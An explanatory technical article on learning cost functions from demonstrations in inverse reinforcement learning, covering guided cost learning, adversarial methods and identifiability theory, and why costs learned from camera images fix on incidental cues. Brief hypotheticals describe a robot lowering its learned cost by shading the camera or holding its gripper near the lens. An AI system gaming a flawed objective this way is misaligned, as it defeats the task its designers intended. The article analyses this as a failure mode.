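# Learning cost functions from images in inverse reinforcement learning: overfitting and underdetermination

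## Learning a cost from demonstrations, and the 2016 attempt from pixels

Inverse reinforcement learning methods, which control engineers call inverse optimal control, infer the objective behind a behaviour from examples of it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies this objective as a score for how well a task is going, and a program searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. The score can be a reward, which is high when things go well, or a cost, which is low when they do. The two differ only in sign, so minimising a cost is the same as maximising the corresponding reward (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, 2025).

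In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) gave a PR2, a research robot with arms and cameras, the task of pouring almonds from one cup into another. A person demonstrated the pour thirty times by moving the robot's arm through it, a method called kinesthetic teaching. The receiving cup was at a different spot each time, within a rectangle of 28 by 13 centimetres. The resulting recordings contain joint angles, gripper positions and camera images, but no labels showing which parts matter. To pour into a cup at a new spot, the robot needs to do something like keep its cup upright on the way, move it over the other cup, then tip it.

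One could try to write that down as a formula, but mistakes in such formulas tend to show up only once the robot moves. For a companion task, setting a plate into a dish rack, Finn and colleagues wrote a cost by hand, and the robot learned a fast, rough motion that cracked one of the plates. In earlier systems, an expert wrote the components of the cost, known as features, and the program learned only how to weight them. A table-tennis model's features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow, and a highway-driving model's included an indicator for driving on the grass. Designing features takes a lot of engineering for each task, and it is harder with camera images because nobody knows a simple formula over pixel values for "the cup is half tipped".

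At each moment the robot is in a state $x_t$, which might include its joint angles, the position of its gripper and some information about the cups. It then takes an action $u_t$, which on the PR2 set the motor torques. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually with some randomness. A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of states and actions from one run of a policy, which on the PR2 lasted five seconds at twenty steps a second. A demonstration is a trajectory that came from the expert. The cost function $c_\theta$ assigns a number to each state and action, and the cost of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers. The adjustable parameters $\theta$ are, in guided cost learning, the weights of a neural network.

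In behavioural cloning, a more direct approach, a network learns to copy the expert's action in each state. This can work well with plenty of data, but a small error takes the robot into a state that no demonstration covered, where its next error is likely to be larger. A learned cost may generalise better, because the robot can search for a low-cost motion in the new situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a current textbook, presents this as the main attraction of inverse reinforcement learning, but also notes that several reward functions can make the same policy optimal, so demonstrations alone do not identify the reward.

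### The maximum-entropy model

People are not optimal, and a method that assumes they are will break on the first clumsy demonstration. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, more than 100,000 miles of them, and with data like that no single set of preferences is likely to make every route the best one available. Their model treats the expert as someone who picks cheap trajectories more often than dear ones, at a definite rate:

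$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))$$

Two trajectories of equal cost are equally likely. A trajectory that costs one unit more is less likely by a factor of about 2.7. The name comes from the derivation: of all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrations in their average features, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preference beyond what the match requires. (The formula is exact when the world responds to actions without chance. Otherwise it needs a further factor for the probability of each transition.)

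The partition function $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(-c_\theta)$ over every physically possible trajectory. It makes the probabilities add up to one, so a demonstration becomes more probable only if its cost falls relative to the costs of the alternatives. Suppose only three trajectories exist, all with cost 1, and the expert demonstrated one of them. The model gives the demonstration a probability of one third. Lowering only its cost to 0 raises that probability to 0.58, but lowering the other two costs to 0 as well brings it back to one third.

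Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, so a method that requires only optimality could return it. Under the exponential model, a flat cost makes thirty careful pours no more likely than thirty random motions, so training moves away from a flat cost. This rules out one degenerate solution but leaves plenty of other ambiguity.

### Guided cost learning

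Training means choosing $\theta$ so that the demonstrations become as probable as possible, and for that one needs $Z$. The taxi problem came with a map. It had some 300,000 road segments with known connections, and dynamic programming could handle the sums. A robot arm has no such map, since its trajectories are continuous and nobody has written down how almonds slide out of a cup. Finn and colleagues therefore estimated $Z$ from trajectories that the robot actually ran. Their loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

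$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

with $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$ in the first sum and $M$ samples $\tau_j$ in the second. It is the mean cost of the demonstrations plus the logarithm of a weighted mean of $\exp(-c_\theta)$ over the samples, and the second term stands in for $\log Z$. Here $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability density with which the robot's own policy produced the sample. Dividing by it is called importance weighting. A policy produces some motions far more often than others, and without the correction the estimate would count its favourites many times over. Finn and colleagues checked this on a simulated point mass whose true distribution they knew: without the weights the method found roughly the right average motion and badly overestimated its spread.

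A gradient descent step on this loss lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, most strongly for samples whose current cost is low relative to how often the policy produces them. The procedure then repeats.

1. Start with a policy, either random or fitted to follow the average demonstration. The PR2 experiments used a fitted one.
2. Run the policy on the robot, record the trajectories, and add them to the pool of all samples so far.
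3. Update the cost network. Draw a small batch of demonstrations and a small batch of samples, take a gradient step on the loss, and repeat.
4. Update the policy so that it achieves a lower cost under the new network while keeping some randomness, with a limit on how far it may move from the previous policy.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

The method produces both a cost and a policy. Older methods nested the loops the other way round, solving the whole control problem again after every small change in the cost, which is impractical on a real arm. The "guided" in the name refers to step 4. If the cost network assigns a low cost to a bad motion, the policy shifts towards that motion, which then appears among the samples, and the next update raises its cost. Older sample-based methods drew all their samples from one fixed distribution, and in simulation, more samples generally did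 not help.

In step 3, Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to the sample set when batches were small, because otherwise the loss could, and often did, diverge to minus infinity. If a network can tell the samples from the demonstrations, it can raise the cost of every sample without limit while keeping the cost of the demonstrations low, so the estimate of $\log Z$ falls forever. Including the demonstrations in both sums prevents this, but the network can still lower the loss by using any difference between the two groups, even one that has nothing to do with pouring.

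### The discriminator as a cost

Later methods mostly describe the same process as classification. The link is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which a generator produces fakes and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. For trajectories, the best possible discriminator outputs $p(\tau)/(p(\tau)+q(\tau))$, where $p$ is the density of the demonstrations and $q$ that of the policy. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, put the maximum-entropy model in the place of $p$, which simplifies to

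$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{1 + Z\,q(\tau)\,e^{c_\theta(\tau)}}$$

They then proved that training this classifier in the usual way is equivalent to guided cost learning. The value of $Z$ that minimises the classifier's loss equals the importance-weighted estimate, the gradient of that loss with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the cost loss, and the generator's loss equals the policy's objective up to a constant. So learning a cost and learning to tell demonstrations from the robot's own attempts are the same optimisation problem, provided the density $q$ is known.

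*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) dropped that proviso. Its discriminator is an ordinary classifier that takes one state and action at a time and outputs a number $D$, near 1 for the learner's behaviour and near 0 for the expert's. The policy is trained with $\log D$ as its cost. Training alternates between a gradient step for the discriminator and a step for the policy until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert. On simulated walking and running tasks, the resulting policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. But once the policy matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and a constant cost gives no signal for training a new policy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis classify the method separately from inverse reinforcement learning because it never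 recovers a cost explicitly.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning fixes this by structuring the discriminator so that one can read a reward from it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set $D = \exp(f)/(\exp(f)+\pi(a|s))$, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and built $f$ from two networks as $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$. Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1, $g$ is the reward one keeps, and $h$ absorbs potential shaping, a kind of change to the reward that leaves the best policy the same. They also reported that the discriminator over whole trajectories from the 2016 proof, which nobody had yet tried in practice, learned very poorly because its estimates were too noisy. For this reason, most later work scores single steps. *Hybrid-AIRL*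 (2025) still describes scaling maximum-entropy methods to complex, high-dimensional problems as a challenge.

The same approach has since been applied to language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a discriminator to tell demonstrations from a language model's own answers and used it as a reward. Its input was only eight features of each answer, such as length and ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out data, the discriminator ranked a random demonstration above a random model answer 83% of the time for answers meant for adults and 91% for those meant for children. But when it picked the best of sixteen answers from the model, the pick beat a random alternative in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the sixteen answers were too alike for the choice to matter much.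 They also note that a discriminator is trained to separate the expert's behavior from the learner's, while improving the learner requires comparing its own attempts with each other.

### The robot experiments

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on two tasks with a real PR2 robot. They report 25 to 30 kinesthetic demonstrations per task in the main text, but thirty for pouring and only twenty for the dish task in the appendix. In the dish task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a particular slot of a rack. Demonstrations covered nine positions along the rack, and the test used a tenth position within the same range. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up in the correct slot unbroken. In the pouring task, they put fifteen almonds in the cup and measured the share that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two positions of that cup. The neural networks representing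 the costs were small, and two penalties kept the costs smooth and decreasing over time.

For comparison, they ran relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method with a fixed sampling distribution. On the pouring task, they also tried an affine cost, which takes the same inputs but has no hidden layers.

| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning, policy learned along with the cost | Guided cost learning, cost re-optimised |
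|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

In the last column, "re-optimised" means that the experimenters froze the learned cost and trained a new policy on it. This worked perfectly on the dish rack, but on pouring, the share of almonds in the cup fell from about 13 in 15 to about 5 in 15.

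A policy can be good even when the cost it learned from is poor, because the two are trained together. During training, the cost only has to indicate how to improve the current policy, and it is corrected every round. A new policy trained from scratch passes through regions where the cost was never corrected. Finn and colleagues describe the learned costs for their harder tasks as explaining the demonstrations only locally. They suggest that rerunning the cost learning for each new cup position helps because the fresh samples expose the network to more of the task's variation. They advise keeping the policy and discarding the cost, which is sensible if the goal is only to get almonds into a cup. That advice is less helpful to anyone who wants to inspect the cost or use it on another robot, and for those purposes the relevant figure is 34%.

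The experiment cannot show whether vision caused the drop, because pouring was also the harder motion. The dish cost received the gripper's position relative to the correct slot, while the pouring cost depended on camera images to locate the target cup. The experiment also included only two cup positions.

The pouring cost received the output of a spatial autoencoder rather than the image itself. The method comes from Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. In the spatial version, several convolutional layers (banks of small learned pattern detectors that slide across the picture) produce a set of maps, each showing where in the image one pattern responds. The network reduces each map to a single pair of coordinates, roughly the point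 of strongest response, then rebuilds a small grey version of the picture from those coordinates alone. It therefore learns to track things whose position explains much of the image, such as a cup.

For the pouring task, Finn, Levine and Abbeel trained such an autoencoder on 3,000 frames from the thirty demonstrations and kept two of its points. The cost network's entire input was 26 numbers, which gave the positions and velocities of three points on the gripper and the two visual points. Two points can carry little information about incidental details such as a change in lighting or someone's sleeve. The visual features were also fixed before the cost was learned, and the autoencoder was not trained to distinguish demonstrations from samples.

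### The attempt from pixels

The obvious next step was to drop the autoencoder and feed the image directly to the cost network. Finn and colleagues tried this and reported it in two sentences of a footnote. They found the problem "too underdetermined to succeed" and thought it probably needed better regularisation designed for images (regularisation is any extra constraint that steers a network away from some of the functions it could fit). They give no architecture or success rate, and do not say which task they tried it on. The footnote is therefore weak evidence. It shows that a capable group with a working method could not learn a cost from pixels in 2016, but not where the attempt failed.

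In the paper's discussion, they say the main challenge of the extension is to avoid overfitting with much larger and more expressive networks. They add that visual inputs "vary dramatically between demonstrations and on-policy samples" (the trajectories the robot produces with its current policy), especially under kinesthetic teaching. They don't explain why kinesthetic teaching makes this worse, but the reason is probably that the camera records the person holding the robot's arm during demonstrations.

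They proposed domain adaptation, a set of computer vision methods for making a network behave alike on two kinds of image, for instance by training its features until a classifier cannot tell which kind an image came from. This would build in the knowledge that demonstrations and samples should look similar in the respects that matter. They called the approach promising but did not test it. Although the 2016 attempt failed, researchers continued to pursue its goal. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) relates guided cost learning to today's visual reward models, which score a robot's progress directly from camera images.

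In the 2016 paper, Finn and colleagues treat three separate problems as one. They call the problem underdetermination in the footnote, warn of overfitting in the discussion, and then describe the cause as a difference between two sets of images. Fixing one of these can leave the others unsolved.

Underdetermination would remain even with unlimited data. For example, one cost might penalize only spilled almonds, while another also rewards moving towards the cup and later cancels that reward with an equal penalty. Both make the same pour optimal, so no number of perfect pours can distinguish them. As Fu and colleagues stress, the difference begins to matter when the robot or its surroundings change, because the second kind of cost may then make the wrong motion optimal. Resolving the ambiguity requires something beyond more demonstrations of the same sort, such as a restriction on the form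 of the cost or data from a different setting.

Overfitting, by contrast, comes from having too little data. Ho and Ermon warn that inverse reinforcement learning over a very large class of costs "can easily overfit when provided a finite dataset". They prove that without regularisation, the resulting policy reproduces the expert's visits to states and actions exactly. With a finite set of recordings, the policy would therefore never enter a state missing from them, even a harmless one. An image network has far more freedom than one that reads 26 numbers, and it could learn to recognise those 3,000 frames by incidental shadows and camera noise. More demonstrations help here, and holding a few back from training will reveal overfitting, since the network will assign them a high cost.

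Testing on held-out demonstrations will not reveal the remaining problem. Suppose a human hand is visible in every demonstration and in none of the robot's own attempts. A cost that is low whenever it detects a hand separates the two sets perfectly. It will also be low for every new demonstration made the same way, so it generalises by the usual standard of machine learning. But the robot pours alone, so pouring better will not bring a hand into view or lower the cost.

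## What demonstrations can and cannot determine about a cost

How accurate a learned cost must be depends on its use. A cost that only has to guide one training run can be wrong about almost all motions outside that run. Retraining from scratch, where the 2016 pouring cost did badly, requires a cost that ranks motions correctly for some distance around the demonstrations. Using the cost on another arm, or with water in place of almonds, requires still more accuracy because the same actions have different consequences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) draws a similar distinction between imitation, for which the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's own, and understanding what somebody wants, for which they must be.

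Even unlimited demonstrations in one setting do not determine a cost that transfers to other settings. A short piece of algebra, usually written in terms of rewards, explains most of why.

### Potential shaping

Take any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward of every step from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

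The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much the future counts: a reward $t$ steps away is worth $\gamma^t$ of its face value. Under the new reward, a step into a high-potential state pays a bonus, and the agent pays it back afterwards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policy the same. The proof takes two lines. Add up the changes along any trajectory:

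$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, so all trajectories from that state gain or lose the same amount and their ranking stands. (Over a fixed horizon, such as a five-second pour, the last potential survives as well, so the cancellation needs a potential of zero at the end.)

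Demonstrations from an expert who chooses with some randomness still cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. The usual model of such an expert is entropy-regularised, or soft-optimal. The expert maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the choices, and therefore picks better actions more often but every action sometimes. This model is related to the maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi drivers, but is defined step by step. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains that shaping changes the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, and that the expert's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between those values.

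### A two-state example

Suppose an agent in state A can stay there or go to state B. Both actions give a reward of 0. B is absorbing, meaning that the agent never leaves it, and gives a reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, being in B has a value of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, so going there from A has a value of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Staying for one step and then going has a value of only 0.5, so the agent goes immediately.

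Shaping this reward with a potential of 4 at B and 0 at A changes the reward for going to $0 + 0.5\times 4 = 2$ and the reward for each step in B to $1 + 0.5\times 4 - 4 = -1$. The task now looks different, because the agent is rewarded for moving to B and penalized for being there, but the choice at A is the same as before.

| Reward | Discount | Going pays | Each step in B pays | Value of going at once | Value of staying once, then going | Best choice |
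|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | go |
| Shaped | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | go |
| True | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 8.1 | go |
| Shaped, same numbers | 0.9 | 2 | −1 | −7 | −6.3 | stay for good (worth 0) |

The last row keeps the shaped reward but raises the discount to 0.9. The fines in B now add up to −10, so going is worth $2 + 0.9\times(-10) = -7$ and the agent stays in A forever, although going is still best under the true reward. The two rewards lead to different choices only when the discount is above two thirds.

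A change in the dynamics, the rule by which actions lead to new states, can cause the same failure even if the discount stays the same. Suppose the network has learned the shaped reward as a function of state and action, the form Finn and colleagues used for their cost. If someone then swaps the two controls, so that "stay" leads to B and "go" leads nowhere, the agent collects 2 per step for pressing "go", worth 4 in total, and never reaches B. If the network had also scored the state reached, the bonus would have depended on arriving in B and the swap would have been harmless. A state-and-action cost has the demonstrator's dynamics built into its values, and the demonstrations don't show which values depend on them.

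### What a second setting adds

How large is this family of look-alike rewards? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answered the question exactly for soft-optimal experts in worlds with finitely many states. Write $\pi(a|s)$ for the expert's policy and $T(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Then choose any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal with $v$ as its value function, the expected total of reward and entropy bonus from each state onwards:

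$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

The policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. With ten states and four actions, the reward has forty entries, but the policy supplies only thirty independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The missing ten are the values of $v$. Behaviour shows which action the expert prefers, but not how much of that preference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the states the action leads to.

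A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor, or in an environment with different dynamics, gives a second equation of this form with its own unknown value function. Both equations must give the same reward, which in the ten-state case makes forty equations in twenty unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two settings differ enough, the reward is determined up to a constant added everywhere, which never affects behaviour. The settings differ enough if only a trivial pair of value functions could produce the same shaping in both.

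That condition is awkward to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. Each row describes how the experts' two unknown value functions enter the reward for one state and action. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than the number of unknown values. When the experts differ only in their discount factor, the test is simpler. The matrix of differences between the actions' transition probabilities must have a rank one less than the number of states.

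The two-state example meets this condition, because staying and going differ in one independent way and the condition requires one fewer than the number of states. Demonstrations from two experts, one with a discount of 0.5 and the other with 0.9, would therefore determine the reward. The far-sighted expert goes to B, which the penalty of −1 per step cannot explain. A second demonstration with the controls swapped would also determine the reward, but one under a different lamp would not, because the lamp does not change what the actions do.

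Two settings that differ only slightly are nearly as bad as one for recovering the reward. Cao and colleagues note that the equations are then close to degenerate, so small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues add that rank is very sensitive to small perturbations, so checking the rank condition on estimated transition probabilities may give the wrong answer. They derive a separate test for that case.

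Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the agent's actions, the reward can't be identified even up to a constant, with any number of experts. Examples of such variables include weather, stock prices and the daylight in a robot laboratory. An expert who prefers bright light and one who prefers dim light will pour almonds identically if neither can change the daylight. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot can't affect the brightness either, but it becomes a problem when the learned cost depends on brightness and the robot finds that it can shade the camera with its own arm.

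But transfer does not require full identification. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which every reward that fits two experts leads to an optimal policy in a particular third environment. For a robotics team that knows where its robot will be deployed, this condition is more useful to check than full identification.

### Restricting the reward to the state

Restricting the form of the reward can also remove the ambiguity. In the two-state example, the shaped reward is 2 for going and 0 for staying from the same state, so no function of the state alone can express it. More generally, Rolland and colleagues note that where two experts with different discount factors would identify a reward, one expert is enough if the reward depends only on the state. This is encouraging for visual costs, many of which are computed from one image at a time.

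Fu and colleagues relied on this restriction when they split their discriminator into a reward $g$ and a shaping term $h$. Kang works out what this split requires for $g$ to equal the true reward up to a constant. The true reward must depend on the state alone, and the dynamics must be deterministic. The possible transitions must also overlap enough to link all the states together. If two groups of states never share a predecessor, $g$ can differ from the true reward by a different constant in each group. Finally, training must reach its exact equilibrium, where the discriminator does no better than chance. Kang shows that failure of any one of these conditions can leave the reward undetermined. Even at exact equilibrium, the discriminator determines only the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which behavioural cloning also estimates, and recovering the reward from it depends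 on the other assumptions.

Pouring almonds fits several of these assumptions poorly. The almonds bounce, a jerky motion may be undesirable even when every frame of it looks fine, and a single image does not capture the full state because it shows no velocities.

### Images the expert never produced

Shaping is only part of the ambiguity, and for images it may be the smaller part. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the earlier results from finite state spaces to general ones, including continuous spaces such as joint angles and pixel values. Two rewards lead a soft-optimal expert to produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and any change on states and actions that the expert visits with probability zero. Cao and colleagues had already noted, for finite state spaces, that the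 expert's behaviour gives no information about states it cannot reach.

The theorem's second clause, on states the expert never visits, matters little with ten states but covers almost every state when the states are images. There are about $10^{9864}$ possible 64-by-64 grey images with 256 shades, and the thirty pours supplied 3,000 frames. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with some probability, so the states it never visits are those that no motion of the arm could produce. These still include every image with a different table, camera angle or robot. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the cost could take any value on these images.

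A trained network still assigns each such picture a cost, which comes from the architecture, the starting weights, the regularisers, and any attempts by the robot in the training set. If similar pictures get similar costs, it is because someone chose a network with that tendency. This can be a good choice, but it is an assumption about pictures that the demonstrations neither support nor contradict.

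The hand on the robot's arm makes this concrete. Let $b$ be 1 in any frame that shows a human hand and 0 otherwise, and let the cost be

$$c(x) = c_{\text{task}}(x) + w\,b(x)$$

During kinesthetic teaching the hand is in view throughout, in the motions that the person chose and equally in the ones that the person could have chosen and didn't. Over a pour of 100 steps, every possible trajectory therefore gains the same $100w$, and in the maximum-entropy model it drops out:

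$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp(-c_{\text{task}}(\tau)-100w)}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp(-c_{\text{task}}(\tau')-100w)} = \frac{\exp(-c_{\text{task}}(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp(-c_{\text{task}}(\tau'))}$$

The demonstrations are exactly as probable with $w = 0$ as with $w = -50$. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the loss is always perfectly flat in the direction of an undetermined weight. They also prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, but this guarantee can cover only directions in which the loss is not flat. A thousand more pours with a hand in view would therefore make the estimate of $c_{\text{task}}$ more precise but would not help determine $w$.

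If the robot works alone and cannot set off the hand detector, the value of $w$ does not matter, because $b$ is 0 in every frame and the term is again the same for all motions. The value can matter if the detector also responds to a gripper held close to the lens. Suppose each spilled almond adds 1 to the cost and $w$ is −0.2. Holding the gripper near the lens for five seconds then lowers the cost by 20, which is more than the 15 that spilling all fifteen almonds would add.

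### What the theorems assume

The positive results above need the transition probabilities, which no one has for camera images. They can be estimated in small problems. In large ones, Kang warns, the error of a standard nonparametric estimate shrinks only like $N^{-c/d}$, where $N$ is the number of samples, $d$ is the dimension of the state and $c$ is a constant that depends on how smooth the dynamics are. If $c = 1$ and $d = 26$, the number of inputs to the 2016 pouring cost, halving the error would take $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, times as many samples. Learned video models do better than such an estimator because they build in assumptions, but identifying the reward then depends on those assumptions too.

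Comparing two settings also requires a shared state space, so that "the cup is half tipped" is the same state in both. This is difficult with images, because a frame with a person's arm in it and a frame with only the robot are different inputs even when the cup is at the same angle. Until something maps both frames to a common description, the second environment adds new unknowns along with its new equations.

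The theorems also assume that the expert is soft-optimal, usually with a known degree of randomness and a known discount factor. People do not behave this way, and an experimenter cannot set a person's discount factor. Skalse and Abate study what happens when the model of the expert is wrong. For optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational experts (the last choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value), they derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a real demonstrator may depart from the model before the inferred reward goes wrong. They note that people are known to depart from the standard model by being sensitive to risk and by discounting the future in a way that fits a hyperbola better than an exponential. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, which found that a wrong model of the expert can produce large errors in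 the reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that assuming the wrong set of options for the demonstrator can be catastrophic. This matters for kinesthetic teaching, because a person who pushes a heavy arm through a pour cannot move it as fast as its motors could. A method that assumes the person could use the motors' full range would infer from the slow pour that the person prefers to move slowly.

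Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the outcome of an action, which matters for transfer. Suppose a pour from a certain height lands half the time and spills otherwise. A reward of 1 for landing and −1 for spilling then has the same average as a reward of 0 for both, and the expert's behaviour depends only on the average. A robot with a steadier gripper would spill less often, so the first reward would favour pouring from that height more than the second would. Skalse and Abate conclude that ambiguity and misspecification will never go away entirely, except perhaps in very narrow domains. That seems right for images, and it makes the choice of demonstrations more important than the choice of algorithm.

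### Choosing where to demonstrate

If a single setting leaves the reward undetermined, the natural remedy is to vary the setting, and work from 2026 is mostly about how to do that efficiently. Some settings narrow down the reward more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes a pair of environments in which teaching in one produces a reward that works in both, while unlimited teaching in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failure in the first. The same dependence on layout appeared across 200 randomly drawn environments.

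In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics under which each demonstration is given. The intended setting is a laboratory that can change an object's placement, mass or friction in a minute but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The learner first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn, until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. It then tracks which directions in reward space remain uncertain, and collects each new demonstration under the dynamics where optimal behaviour is most sensitive to those directions. The worst shortfall over the available environments then shrinks roughly as one over the number of rounds, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available. For environments outside the set, a bias can remain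 however much data is collected. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

The guarantee holds for finitely many states and actions, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an expert whose randomness is known. If the assumed randomness is wrong, the guarantee still holds, with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. A cost network that takes pixels as input meets none of these conditions, but the principle should still apply, including to the 2016 pouring demonstrations. Moving the cup to thirty places gave the network more states to learn from and left fewer unvisited. It could do little about shaping, because the cancellation happens from every starting state. Separating what the expert values from how the arm and the almonds behave would require changing that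 behaviour, for example by using a heavier cup or pouring a liquid.

Pooling tasks is an easier way to cover more states. Demonstrations of one task usually cover only a narrow part of the state space. A more erratic expert visits more states, but each choice reveals less about the reward. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) fits many experts with different rewards in one environment and assumes that a small number of shared components explains all their policies. The method can then infer an expert's reward in states that expert never visited, provided that the experts who did visit them differ enough to determine the components there. In tests on three domains, it recovered rewards in such states better than separate fits did. For a robot, the equivalent would be a hundred chores in the same kitchen, but the hand would still be in view in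 all of them. Pooling also does not resolve the ambiguity from shaping, which Tran and colleagues remove by assuming that the average reward in each state is known.

Nearly every method that returns a single reward makes some such choice. In the economists' version, which Kang describes, the analyst sets the reward for one action in each state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a least-squares criterion, and states that this selects one of the compatible rewards without removing the ambiguity. Kang calls the economists' choice a normalisation and not a restriction, which is fair as long as the environment stays the same. When the reward is transferred to a different environment, the choice can affect what the agent does.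 In the two-state example, two choices fit the original expert perfectly but lead to different behaviour when the discount factor rises to 0.9. Setting the reward for B to 0 per step gives going a reward of 1, and the agent still goes. Setting it to −1 yields the shaped reward, and the agent stays.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) takes the normalisation as given and examines how estimation errors carry over from one environment to another. The usual procedure is to learn the reward in the source environment, freeze it, and train a policy on it in the target, so any error in the first stage passes directly into the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations of both environments together, which cancels this effect to first order, so small errors in the source stage affect the result much less. The two procedures agree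 with unlimited data, but the joint method does better with finite samples, and experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported this. The joint method requires data from the target environment while the reward is still being learned, a shared state space, a soft-optimal expert in the source, and demonstrations that cover the states the target policy will visit.

A camera causes the most trouble with that last requirement. Changes of mass, friction or liquid can separate a reward from its shaped versions, but if a person guides the arm every time, the hand is still in every frame and $w$ is no more constrained than before. Demonstrations by remote control would remove the hand and bring the expert's images closer to the robot's own, but they would not determine $w$ either, since $b$ would be 0 throughout. Only a demonstrator who could choose whether to keep a hand in view, and who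 had to give something up for that choice, would provide any evidence about $w$.

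## How a network separates demonstrations from robot samples without learning the task

In the maximum-entropy model, the demonstrations don't determine the weight $w$ on a visible hand. Its term cancels because every pour the teacher could have made would also have had a hand in it. Guided cost learning has no recordings of those other pours, so it estimates the partition function from trajectories that the robot produces alone. With no hand in these trajectories, the term no longer cancels, and each gradient step makes $w$ more negative until its magnitude is large.

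### Where the two sets of images differ

Teaching by remote control removes the teacher's hand and sleeve from the images, but many other differences remain between the demonstrations and the robot's samples. The demonstrations are recorded first, sometimes weeks earlier, and in the meantime the daylight changes, somebody replaces a lamp or knocks the camera, and the gripper gets scratched. If the demonstrator is another model of robot, or a person using their own hands, the images also show a different body.

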